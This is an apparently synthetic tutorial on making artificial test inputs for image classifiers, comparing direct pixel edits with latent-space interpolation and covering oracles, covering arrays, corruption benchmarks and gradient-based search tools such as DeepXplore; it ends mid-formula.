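# Synthetic inputs for probing a model: changing the data directly or interpolating in latent space

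## What synthetic probing inputs are, and the ideas needed to judge them

A synthetic probing input is an artificial example that a tester makes to find out how a trained machine-learning model behaves on it. Testers mostly want these inputs for corner cases, which are rare inputs, or rare combinations of ordinary features, that the model should still handle. The inputs can be images, text or sound, and testers make them in one of two ways. They can change an existing example's pixels, words or waveform directly, or they can change the list of numbers that a separate model, called a generator, turns into an example.

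Whether the tester changes the data directly or interpolates in latent space, a wrong answer has two possible explanations. The model under test may have a real weakness, or the input may be at fault. For example, an image of a digit may have become a smear that nobody could read, or it may have turned into a different digit. Most of the difficulty is in telling these two explanations apart.

Handwritten digits make a convenient example because anyone can check the result by eye. The usual dataset is MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, of which 10,000 are for testing. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018), which presents a toolkit for measuring and altering the shapes of these digits, reports training a small convolutional network that classified 98.95% of the test images correctly. A tester who wants to know how such a network handles thick,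 strongly slanted sevens can't learn much about this from the test score. If twenty of the test images were sevens like that, getting them all wrong would lower the network's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Two ways to make a thick, slanted seven

The network receives an MNIST image as 784 numbers, one brightness value from 0 to 255 for each pixel of a 28 by 28 grid. Data space is the set of all such lists, and each possible image is one point in it. On the direct route, the tester starts from a real seven, the seed, and changes those numbers, knowing exactly what has changed and by how much. Slanting the seven is a horizontal shear. To slant it by an angle $\alpha$, the tester moves each pixel at height $y$ above the digit's centre sideways by $y\tan\alpha$, so the top and bottom move in opposite directions. To thicken the strokes, Castro and colleagues enlarge the image to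 four times its width and height, turn it into pure black and white, grow the white area outwards by the radius of a small disc and shrink the image back. They scale the disc to the digit's stroke width to make the strokes about twice as thick, and they consider most of the results very plausible as digits.

The other route runs through a latent space, the space of vectors that a generator decodes into images. The tester picks two real sevens, say a thick upright one and a thin slanted one, and an encoder network converts them into latent vectors $z_A$ and $z_B$. Interpolation then means choosing a point on a path between the two, in the simplest case on the straight line

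$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_A+t\,z_B,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and decoding it into a new image. With luck the midpoint gives a seven that is fairly thick and fairly slanted. Nobody set either amount, though, and other features may have shifted too, such as the length of the bar, so the tester has to measure what came out. Averaging the pixels of the two images would be no substitute. It gives two faint sevens printed over each other.

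*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes between changing raw training data and changing it in feature space, meaning the intermediate representations inside a network. It notes that turning altered features back into an input requires a trained decoder. In training, one can skip that step and pass the altered features to the remaining layers, but a tester needs the decoded image so that someone can look at it and say which digit it shows.

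### How a generator turns a latent vector into an image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every latent coordinate. During training, the decoder reconstructs the image from a vector $z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution departs from a standard normal one. Because of the noise, nearby vectors must decode to similar images, and the penalty keeps the vectors close together around the origin, so a point between the vectors for two images of sevens tends to decode to something that looks like a digit. After training, generating a new image takes a single run of the decoder.

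A plain generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns a random latent vector into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates which images are real and which are generated. The two networks are trained against each other. A tester with such a GAN therefore starts from a random vector rather than a real image of a seven, though some versions also take the desired class as an input. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the variety in its training data, so it could miss the corner cases a tester needs. Castro and colleagues compared stroke thickness, slant and other measurements of digits from two GANs with those of the real test digits. They found no detectable departure from the real distribution when the latent vector had 64 numbers, but a clear one when it had two.

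To train a diffusion model, one adds noise to images in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to undo the steps. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The starting noise serves as the latent vector, so a different start gives a different picture. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that denoises an encoded form of the image, guided towards the wanted class by a written prompt, and then decodes the result into pixels. Repeated denoising is slow, and one digit took about 961 milliseconds, against 0.27 for their VAE and 0.7 for their GAN. The latent vector had 16,384 numbers, about twenty times the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, although introductions to the subject often suggest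 that latent spaces are small. The VAE's latent vector had 400 numbers and the GAN's had 100.

Any generator depends on its training images. Castro and colleagues trained an autoencoder (roughly, a VAE without the random element) only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels, then gave it digits with thicker strokes. Its reconstructions were consistently thinner than the originals. In the same way, a tester working in latent space could try to generate the thick seven but end up probing the model with an ordinary seven.

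### The data manifold

Direct editing has the opposite weakness, because nothing in data space keeps an altered image near the real digits. Nearly all of data space is far from any digit. With 256 brightness levels and 784 pixels, there are $256^{784}$ possible images, a number 1,889 digits long. Choosing the pixel values at random almost always produces static.

The data manifold hypothesis holds that real inputs lie on or near a thin, usually curved surface inside this enormous space. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, so a few coordinates can describe the neighbourhood of any point on it. The Earth's surface needs two, although it sits in three-dimensional space. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) calls the number of coordinates the intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the surrounding space, here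 784, the ambient dimension. For sevens, the coordinates would be things like slant, stroke thickness and bar length, which a writer can vary a little and still write a seven. The double image from averaged pixels shows that the surface is curved, because the straight line between two sevens in data space leaves it.

How many coordinates do digits need? Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number from distances between neighbouring images. Write $r_j$ for the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. With $k$ neighbours, the estimate at that image is

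$$\hat d=\frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

In a space of many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours all lie at almost the same distance, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. For MNIST, the estimate combined over the images rose from 7 to 13 as $k$ increased from 3 to 20. In a control test on pictures from a GAN in which only ten latent numbers could vary, the estimates settled around ten.

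Estimates of the dimension vary with the method. *Morpho-MNIST* uses the same digits as MNIST, yet *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) lists work that reconstructs MNIST accurately from as few as five latent numbers. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that the common nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the true dimension, and that the gap widens as the dimension grows. They also describe the validity of the manifold hypothesis as still under debate, so it is best to treat it as a working hypothesis. The tester's argument depends only on the weaker claim that digits fill a tiny part of data space, which is hard to doubt given the number of possible images.

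The surface may also come in several separate pieces. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, observe that one can probably deform any handwritten 2 into any other 2 without leaving the 2s, whereas the way from a 2 to an 8 likely passes through images that are neither. They prove that a continuous generator with a connected latent space can't reproduce separate pieces, because its output is also connected and so some of its images must fall in the gaps. Their evidence that real data have gaps is indirect. On MNIST, ten generators, one per digit, produced better images than a single generator of the same design (13.5 against 19.1 on a quality score where lower is better). The total computation was the same, since each of the ten trained only on its own digit's images. Their larger combined number of parameters can't account for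 the gain, because ten generators trained on a random split of the data did worse than the single one (23.7). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the single generator did better than the per-class generators, which the researchers attribute to too few images per class. If the gaps are real, a tester who interpolates between a seven and a one should expect some in-between images that belong to no class, and the tester can learn little about the model from a strange answer on one of those.

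It is hard to tell from the data alone where the manifold ends, because corner cases by definition lie where real examples are sparse. For example, people have to judge whether a very thick, very slanted seven is a rare digit or no longer a digit.

### Realistic, on the manifold, valid, label-preserving

Four properties of a synthetic input are easy to confuse. An input is realistic if a person would take it for a real example. It is on the manifold if it lies where real data from the domain lie. It is valid, as *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines the term, if a human can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. It preserves the label if it belongs to the same class as its seed.

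An input can be valid without being realistic. Riccio and Tonella mention a digitally altered picture of a dog that looks quite unreal but is still plainly an animal. In their digit experiments, one tool that can change any pixel often left the background not fully black, which never happens in MNIST. Those images are off the manifold, but people could still read most of them. A photograph of a seven in dark ink on white paper is realistic and valid, but it is also off the MNIST manifold because MNIST digits are pale on black. A real writer's hurried scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is realistic and on the manifold, but it is invalid because nobody can label it with confidence.

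Inputs cause the most trouble when they have every desired property except label preservation. Suppose the open end of a 5's lower curve grows until it touches the stroke above. The result is a clean, realistic, valid 6. A model that answers "6" is right, but a tester who still expects "5" will wrongly record a failure. This is not rare when inputs are generated in latent space. Riccio and Tonella used only 5s as digit seeds. With Sinvad, a tool that perturbs the latent vectors of a VAE, human assessors found the resulting MNIST images valid but still saw a 5 in only 58% of them. The assessors also took one of Sinvad's house-number images, made from a 5, for a 1.

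Whether a change keeps the label depends on the task as well as the image. Wörmann and colleagues give the example of colour distortion, which is harmless for reading licence plates but damaging for identifying birds, because colour often distinguishes species.

A usable failure is a wrong answer on a valid input that has kept its label. The input need not be realistic or close to the manifold, but both properties affect how much the failure matters. Faint noise over a seven can produce a usable failure, but Riccio and Tonella consider such inputs more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because they would rarely arise without a deliberate attack or a faulty camera. Thick, slanted sevens are written every day by people with marker pens and slanted handwriting, so a failure on one of these points to errors in ordinary use.

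### Why the classifier gives no warning

Conventional software often rejects bad input. A square-root function for positive numbers is supposed to raise an exception when it receives a negative one. A neural network has no such precondition, and accepts anything of the right shape. Riccio and Tonella give the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car and returns the name of an animal, with no error. The reason lies in the output layer. A digit classifier computes ten scores $s_0,\dots,s_9$ and usually converts them with the softmax function,

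$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9}e^{s_j}},$$

into ten positive numbers that always add up to one. There is no eleventh output for "not a digit", so static, a blank square and a photograph of a shoe each get shares that add up to one, and the largest share becomes the answer.

Castro and colleagues tested whether a model is less certain on inputs unlike its training data, using a classifier that had seen only digits with strokes under 3 pixels. They ran it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and used the disagreement between runs as a measure of uncertainty. Average uncertainty was higher for much thicker digits, but it did not jump at the 3-pixel limit. When one digit from inside the training range was paired with one from outside it, the digit from outside had the higher uncertainty about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

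## Choosing the features to vary and the answer to expect

A classifier returns an answer for any input, so testers have to decide which answer would be right. They do best to decide this, the purpose of the test and the features to vary before making any images, because an image that suits one kind of test can be useless for another.

### Robustness, generalisation and boundary tests

In a robustness test, the tester makes a small change to a seed and checks that the answer stays the same. Direct editing suits this test better because the tester knows the size of the change, whereas a latent step of fixed length may barely alter one digit and transform another.

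Even with direct editing, the setting on the dial isn't the change that a person sees. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one hides them. They therefore measure visual change as

$$\Delta_v=1-\mathrm{VIF},$$

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an image-quality score that equals 1 when the edited picture is as good as the original. They set $\Delta_v$ to zero if the edit is invisible or improves the picture. In experiments with about 2,000 people, they estimated how much change people tolerate when recognising cars under eight transformations. For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84 if the model's accuracy was the criterion. A "small" change in this sense can be very visible. The measure suits noise, blur and changes of brightness, but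 not a shear, which moves pixels around without degrading them.

A generalisation test uses a new but legitimate input, such as a seven in unfamiliar handwriting. Interpolating in latent space suits this better than editing a seed directly, because a generator can produce whole new digits, while an edited seed keeps most of its original features. If a feature is missing from the generator's training data, the tester has to add it by editing the data directly.

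In a boundary test, the tester looks for the point where the answer flips, say from 7 to 1. A natural way to find it is to follow a latent path from a seven towards a one. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, moved each seed's latent vector towards examples of other classes. They divided each path into ten steps and stopped at the fifth, because later images increasingly resembled the other example instead of the seed. The answer has to change somewhere between a seven and a one, so a flip is a failure only if the image is still plainly a seven.

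### Four oracles

The simplest oracle expects the model to give the seed's label. A seven with a slight slant is still a seven, so any other answer is wrong. This assumes that the change preserved the label, but latent changes often alter it, as Riccio and Tonella found with their 5s. The tester can then record false failures and also miss real ones, because a model that still answers "5" when the digit has become a 6 passes the test.

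Metamorphic testing checks whether the model's answers to two inputs satisfy a stated relation. Usually the answers should be equal, but if a tester mirrors a picture of a road from left to right, the steering angle should change sign. The tester doesn't need labels but must be confident that the relation holds. A model can pass while being consistently wrong, for example by reading a 7 as a 1 both before and after an edit.

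When the model's answer changes between the seed and the variant, the tester has evidence of instability, but not yet of an error on the variant. If both images have the same true label, at least one answer is wrong, but it may be the answer to the seed. If the true label changed too, both answers may be right. The tester can call the answer to the variant an error only after establishing that the model got the seed right and that the variant kept its label. In their single-model experiments, Duan and colleagues start from correctly classified seeds, which establishes the first point but not the second. They therefore treat changed predictions as violations of stability, and explicitly not as definitive semantic errors.

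The choice between these two oracles can change which images belong in the test. Hu and colleagues set separate limits for preserving accuracy and for preserving the model's predictions. For frost, these limits were 0.84 and 0.91, respectively.

Differential testing gives the same input to two models trained for the same task and flags any disagreement. It needs neither a label nor a seed image, so it is convenient for images generated from scratch. If the image has one correct answer, a disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, though not necessarily the model under test. If the image is an unreadable smear, a disagreement is not useful evidence about either model. Two models trained on the same data may well share a weakness, which the test would miss.

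For outputs such as steering angles, the tester also has to decide how far apart two answers must be to count as a disagreement. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) count a disagreement only if the two angles have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. Under this rule, two models that both steer left pass, even if one turns gently and the other sharply.

The fourth oracle is a person who labels the finished image. Only this oracle can directly catch an unreadable digit or a changed class. It assumes that people can agree on the answer, and it is slow and expensive for thousands of images. The labels can also mislead if people have to choose a digit when they see none, so the labelling protocol, covered in the section on checking the inputs, affects the result. Hu and colleagues reduce the cost by using human judgements to set a limit on each transformation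 and then running the tests automatically. The limit is a statistical estimate, so individual images within it may still be unrecognisable.

### Covering combinations of features

Ten features with three levels each give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations, far too many if a person has to look at each image. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every combination of levels for any few features appears in at least one test. In the pairwise version, the tests must include every pair of levels for every two features. A table of tests with this property is called a covering array.

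Four features of a seven make a small example. They have 81 combinations, but these nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Slant | Stroke | Bar | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | thin | short | small |
| 2 | none | medium | medium | large |
| 3 | none | thick | long | medium |
| 4 | moderate | thin | medium | medium |
| 5 | moderate | medium | long | small |
| 6 | moderate | thick | short | large |
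| 7 | strong | thin | long | large |
| 8 | strong | medium | short | medium |
| 9 | strong | thick | medium | small |

The tests pair every level of each feature with every level of every other feature. Strong slant, for example, occurs with each stroke thickness, bar length and size. Ten features form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, so the tests must cover 405 combinations. One test covers 45 of them, so nine tests would suffice if no combination were repeated, but no such arrangement exists for ten features. The minimum is 14, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019). A ready-made array may contain more, since Grömping warns in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that the easily available ones are sometimes substantially larger than the best known.

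The saving depends on a pattern found in conventional software, where most failures involve interactions between only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. It is less certain that neural networks fail in the same way. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) notes that the tester also has to divide continuous features into levels. If "strong slant" means 20 degrees, the tests don't show how the model behaves at 35. One image per row is weak evidence, so a tester would normally apply each row to many seeds.

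Pairwise coverage also leaves many three-way combinations untested. Ten features with three levels each have 3,240 of them, and 14 tests can include at most 1,680. If a model fails only on sevens that are thick, slanted and small, the array may miss the failure.

### Predicting the effect of combined changes

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, a framework presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE, try to predict the higher-order results instead of running them. The tester chooses several direct edits, such as brightness, zoom and motion blur, each with severity levels from 0 (no change) to 5. For each combination of severities $\sigma$, the robustness score is the share of the $n$ test images that the model still classifies correctly:

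$$r_\sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(\pi_\sigma(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

Here $\pi_\sigma$ applies the edits to image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the image's original label, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Three edits give 216 combinations, of which 125 use all three at once. If the edits acted independently and scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on their own, the combination would score $0.9\times0.8\times0.7=0.504$. Since edits often interact, TestifAI runs the 91 combinations that use at most two edits and trains a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the results to predict the other 125. This saves 58% of the model runs. Stopping each test once its score had settled raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on four of the five benchmarks.

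On those benchmarks, four with images and one with pairs of questions, more than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the true ones, though this includes combinations that the forest had seen in training. A harder test used the 27 combinations in which all three edits had severity 3 or more, none of which were in the training data. The error in the average score for this group was at most 0.109. This is accurate enough to find the conditions under which a model deteriorates badly, but not to certify that it stays above, say, 99%. The predictions can be worse when edits interact in ways that don't show up in pairs, and Arif and colleagues recommend running some three-way tests if the tester suspects such interactions.

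The score relies on the seed's label, so if zoom and blur together make a digit unreadable, the model is still penalised for misreading it. TestifAI users must therefore choose edits that keep images valid. Arif and colleagues tried predicting an automatic image-quality score so that users could exclude poor images, but found that images with equal scores could be recognisable or unrecognisable. Total severity was not a reliable guide either, since they judged one edited version of a driving scene probably valid and another with the same total probably invalid.

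### Covering the latent space

TestifAI needs someone to name and program each edit. CIT4DNN avoids this by using the coordinates of a VAE's latent vector as the features. Dola and colleagues divide each coordinate into intervals of equal probability under the standard normal distribution. For four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. A covering array then lists combinations of intervals, and the program picks a latent vector for each combination and decodes it into an image.

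One MNIST experiment used nine coordinates with 20 intervals each, which gives $20^9$, or 512 billion, combinations. Within the region that contains 99% of the probability, 14,658 images covered all three-way combinations. Random sampling needed about 100,000 images for the same coverage.

Dola and colleagues generate rare inputs by choosing latent vectors of unusual length. In a space with many coordinates, most random vectors have similar lengths, so very short and very long ones are both rare. Their rarest region contains lengths outside the range that holds 99.99% of the probability but inside the range that holds 99.9999%. A random vector lands there about once in 10,000 draws. The covering array leaves out combinations that can't produce such a length, and if a chosen vector misses the region, a constraint solver finds another one in the same intervals. For MNIST, this method covered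 every possible three-way combination in 74 seconds, while random sampling covered 88% of them in an hour, after about 1.5 billion draws.

They then counted how often two classifiers disagreed. The last column of the table adds the two classifiers' error rates on real test images. The classifiers can't disagree on a larger share of those images than this sum, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.

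| Dataset | Disagreement, ordinary region | Disagreement, rarest region | Maximum on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |

Disagreement increased with rarity on all three datasets and on aircraft runway images, but not on images from a driving simulator. Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become denser as inputs become rarer. The last column is a reason for caution, because even the ordinary generated images caused more disagreement than real ones could. The generated images may contain more hard cases, or the VAE may blur them or produce digits between classes. The researchers tested realism only in the ordinary region, where CIT4DNN's images were about as realistic as random images from the same VAE. They expect images from too far out in the latent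 space to stop resembling the training data. Many of the inputs behind the increase in the rarest region may therefore not be usable failures.

Tests can cover the whole latent space and still miss real inputs, because a covering array can't include images that the generator doesn't produce. Dola and colleagues used a separate image-recognition network to check how many real test images had a VAE-generated image close by. The share was 75% for MNIST and only 27% for the driving simulator.

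Duan and colleagues later compared CIT4DNN with their own boundary search, using 10,000 generated images per method. On MNIST, the boundary search produced 2,756 disagreements between the two models and CIT4DNN produced 718. The boundary search also produced more on FashionMNIST and SVHN. The comparison favours a method that moves images towards other classes, where even a person may be unsure of the label. They didn't measure how far the images had drifted from their seeds in this experiment, so the higher count doesn't show that the boundary search found more usable failures.

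A latent coordinate also need not match any feature that a person can name. One coordinate may change slant and thickness together, or slant may depend on several coordinates. The standard normal distribution doesn't tie features to particular coordinates, because it stays the same when the axes are rotated. CIT4DNN uses this symmetry to get new tests by shuffling the columns of a finished array, without regard to what any coordinate depicts. *TestifAI* notes that CIT4DNN doesn't guarantee semantically meaningful changes, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that manipulating latent spaces can make inputs lose their semantic validity.

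In practice, covering latent combinations also seems to spread the visible features. Dola and colleagues measured the brightness, orientation and pen movements of their digits. Their ordinary and rare images together filled more of the possible combinations than the images from DeepHyperion-CS, a tool that searches over these features directly. But a tester who needs every pairing of slant and stroke thickness can't assume the latent array covers them all, and has to either measure both features in the decoded images or first find latent directions that control them.

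## Making the inputs in data space

A tester who needs every combination of slant and stroke thickness can make each one by editing images of real digits, without an encoder or a generator. These edits differ in how far they usually move an image from the original and in how soon they risk making its label wrong.

### From brighter images to averaged ones

The table lists the usual operations, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic, with handwritten digits as the main example.

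| Operation | Setting | Feature it isolates | Where the label breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | amount added to every pixel | overall lighting | when strokes and background reach the same value |
| Noise | standard deviation of the random amounts | grain, as in poor light | when the grain hides the strokes |
| Rotation | angle | orientation | for a 6, at about 90 degrees |
| Scaling | factor | apparent size | when strokes vanish or the digit outgrows the frame |
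| Blur | width of the blur | focus or camera movement | when the blur closes the gap that separates a 5 from a 6 |
| Fog or snow | density | visibility | when too little contrast remains |
| Occlusion | size and position of the patch | reliance on one part | when the patch hides the bar of a 7, leaving a 1 |
| Pasting | object, size and position | response to an added object | when the object hides the original one or changes the right answer |
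| Averaging | share of each image | none; it shows behaviour between examples | for two classes, near equal shares at the latest |

Changing the brightness or adding noise alters pixel values without moving any part of the image. To brighten an image, the tester adds the same amount $b$ to each pixel and caps the result at 255. With white strokes on a black background, the background rises to $b$ while the strokes stay at 255. The contrast is then $255-b$, and at $b=255$ the image is blank. To add noise, the tester adds a different random amount to each pixel. Digits become unreadable at different noise levels, because thin strokes disappear in the grain sooner than thick ones.

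Rotating a digit can change its correct label. A 6 turned by $\theta$ degrees is $180-\theta$ degrees away from an upright 9, so beyond about 90 degrees it is closer to a 9 than to a 6, and at 180 degrees it is a 9. A 0 or an 8 is still the same digit after a half-turn, so one rotation limit can't suit all ten digits. Rotation also softens the image slightly, because the turned pixels don't line up with the grid and the program computes each new pixel from several old ones. To measure the effect of this resampling, the tester can rotate the image and then rotate it back. The digit is then upright again, so any new errors on the restored image come from the resampling.

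Fog, occlusion, pasting and averaging are all versions of one formula. At each pixel, the program mixes the seed $x$ with a second image $u$:

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,u,\qquad 0\le m\le 1.$$

For fog, $u$ is a pale, cloudy texture and $m$ is its density. For occlusion, $u$ is a flat colour, and $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. For pasting, $u$ contains the new object and $m$ is 1 inside its outline. For averaging, $u$ is another complete example and $m$ has the same value everywhere.

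A uniform layer of fog isn't quite realistic, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes a later dataset, ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for the scene's geometry. If the tester instead pastes a pedestrian onto an empty road, the right answer should change, so the seed's label can no longer serve as the oracle. The pedestrian may also have a hard edge or the wrong lighting, and the model may react to those flaws. Pasting in a harmless object, cut out in the same way, helps separate the model's reaction to the flaws from its reaction to the pedestrian.

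### A severity sweep

Most of these settings are numbers, so a tester can increase one in steps and see where the model's answers go wrong. In the following sweep, which uses invented figures, the tester rotates 1,000 test digits by each of several angles and counts the answers that differ from the seed's label. People then look at the misclassified images. If they can still confidently read the seed's digit in an image, the tester counts it as a usable failure.

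| Rotation | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Usable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99.0% | 10 | 8 |
| 15° | 98.2% | 18 | 15 |
| 30° | 94.1% | 59 | 50 |
| 45° | 80.8% | 192 | 163 |
| 60° | 59.0% | 410 | 325 |
| 90° | 21.5% | 785 | 510 |

Suppose the tester decided in advance that a loss of ten percentage points is too much. Accuracy then has to stay above 89%, and it crosses this limit between 30 and 45 degrees. If it falls in a straight line between those two angles, the crossing is at

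$$30+15\times\frac{94.1-89.0}{94.1-80.8}\approx 36\text{ degrees}.$$

With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 89% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. Since the line falls by 0.89 points per degree, the crossing could lie about two degrees to either side of the estimate. A second sweep from 32 to 40 degrees, in steps of one degree, would show whether it was fair to assume a straight line.

The last column separates the model's errors from those of the test. At 45 degrees, 163 of the 192 wrong answers are usable failures. At 90 degrees, only 510 of the 785 are, so the accuracy of 21.5% makes the model look worse than it is. The tester should also plot each digit separately. If the sweep continued to 180 degrees, accuracy on 0s and 8s would probably recover, while a good model would score close to zero on 6s because it would correctly answer "9".

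Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, under 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers became right. These changes were unstable, however, and the models' confidence became a worse guide to whether their answers were right. A tester who looks only at accuracy could mistake the increase for robustness.

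*SwordBench* (2026) plots the accuracy of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, against five levels of corruption. Accuracy drops visibly starting at level 3 for Gaussian noise and at level 4 for shot noise, the grain caused by light arriving in discrete particles. The researchers left level 5 out of their main tests because it often obscures the object, in which case we could learn little about the model from a wrong answer.

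### Corruption benchmarks

These five levels come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions, from noise and blur to frost and JPEG compression, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With five severities each, this gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's error rates by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. For corruption $c$ and severity $s$, the corruption error is

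$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over all 15 corruptions is 100% for AlexNet by definition, and it was 76.7% for ResNet-50. On the original photographs, ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its advantage was smaller on the corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that corruption reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by about as much as AlexNet's.

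The corruption error is convenient for comparing networks, but it sums the errors at all five severity levels, so it can't show where accuracy drops. Two networks can have the same score even if one's accuracy declines steadily and the other's collapses at level 4. A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, contains sequences in which an image changes gradually. In one, the photograph slides sideways by one pixel per frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich counted how often a network's answer changed from one frame to the next, which measures stability without using the label.

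More recent models have uneven weaknesses. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of change, in 133 settings, to pictures for 11 open-weight vision-language models. Their main results cover nine of the models, which score between 85% and 91% on the unaltered pictures in MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, whereas the lowest level of glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from enlarging the picture by resampling and from distorting it elastically. "Low" and "high" are therefore a poor guide for comparing different corruptions, and each corruption needs its own sweep. Rotation and scaling also resample the image, so the rotate-and-return check is worth doing and takes little effort.

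Saxena and colleagues also ran the questions without the pictures. InternVL3.5-4B, one of the smaller models, scored 86.3% with the pictures and 41.4% without them. In its worst setting, its score fell by 30.5 points to 55.8%, losing about two-thirds of the gain from having the pictures. Without this baseline, a tester might take 55.8% as evidence that the model was still using the pictures fairly well.

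Some of the losses may come from the scoring rather than the models. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge and reasoning. Saxena and colleagues conclude that perception depends on absolute colours. But they scored the models against the original answers, and if a question asks for the colour of a car, inversion changes the right answer. Turning a picture upside down also changes the right answers to questions about what is above what. Separating these cases from real model errors would require checking the questions one by one.

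### Searching for changes that cause errors

A corruption benchmark measures average performance under changes that someone chose in advance. A search uses the model under test to choose the change.

*DeepXplore* (2017) describes a search that needs at least two models for the same task. It starts from a seed that all of them put in the same class $c$, and picks one model, $j$, at random. It then tries to lower that model's confidence in $c$ while keeping the others' confidence high. Another aim is to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated, on the theory that this exercises more of what the network has learned. Together, these aims give the quantity to maximise:

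$$\sum_{k\ne j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to class $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the output of an inactive neuron, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. The program computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the total. It then changes the image slightly in that direction, repeating both steps until the models disagree.

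DeepXplore restricts its search to changes that a camera might produce, because an unrestricted search could alter any pixel. It can brighten or darken the whole image, alter one rectangle, or add small dark patches like dirt on the lens. The lighting restriction leaves only one number to vary, so an ordinary brightness sweep would produce much the same images. Changing the lighting produced 827 to 1,968 disagreements from 2,000 seeds for the three digit classifiers, and almost 2,000 for each of three ImageNet classifiers. Apart from keeping pixel values in range, DeepXplore doesn't limit the size of the change, so these counts don't show how many of the images people could still recognise.

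The number of disagreements also doesn't measure how many separate weaknesses the models have. *DeepXplore* notes that tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. Rewarding inputs that activate new neurons was meant to make the tests more diverse. The reward raised the diversity score in three comparisons on MNIST. In one, the score rose from 237.9 to 283.3, while the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. But the score is the average distance between the new images and their seed, so a higher score shows that the images moved further from the seed, which they could do without differing much from one another.

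DLFuzz, by Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), needs only one model. If $p_c$ is the model's confidence in its original answer and $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are its confidences in the next most likely classes, the program maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i-p_c+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}n_i,$$

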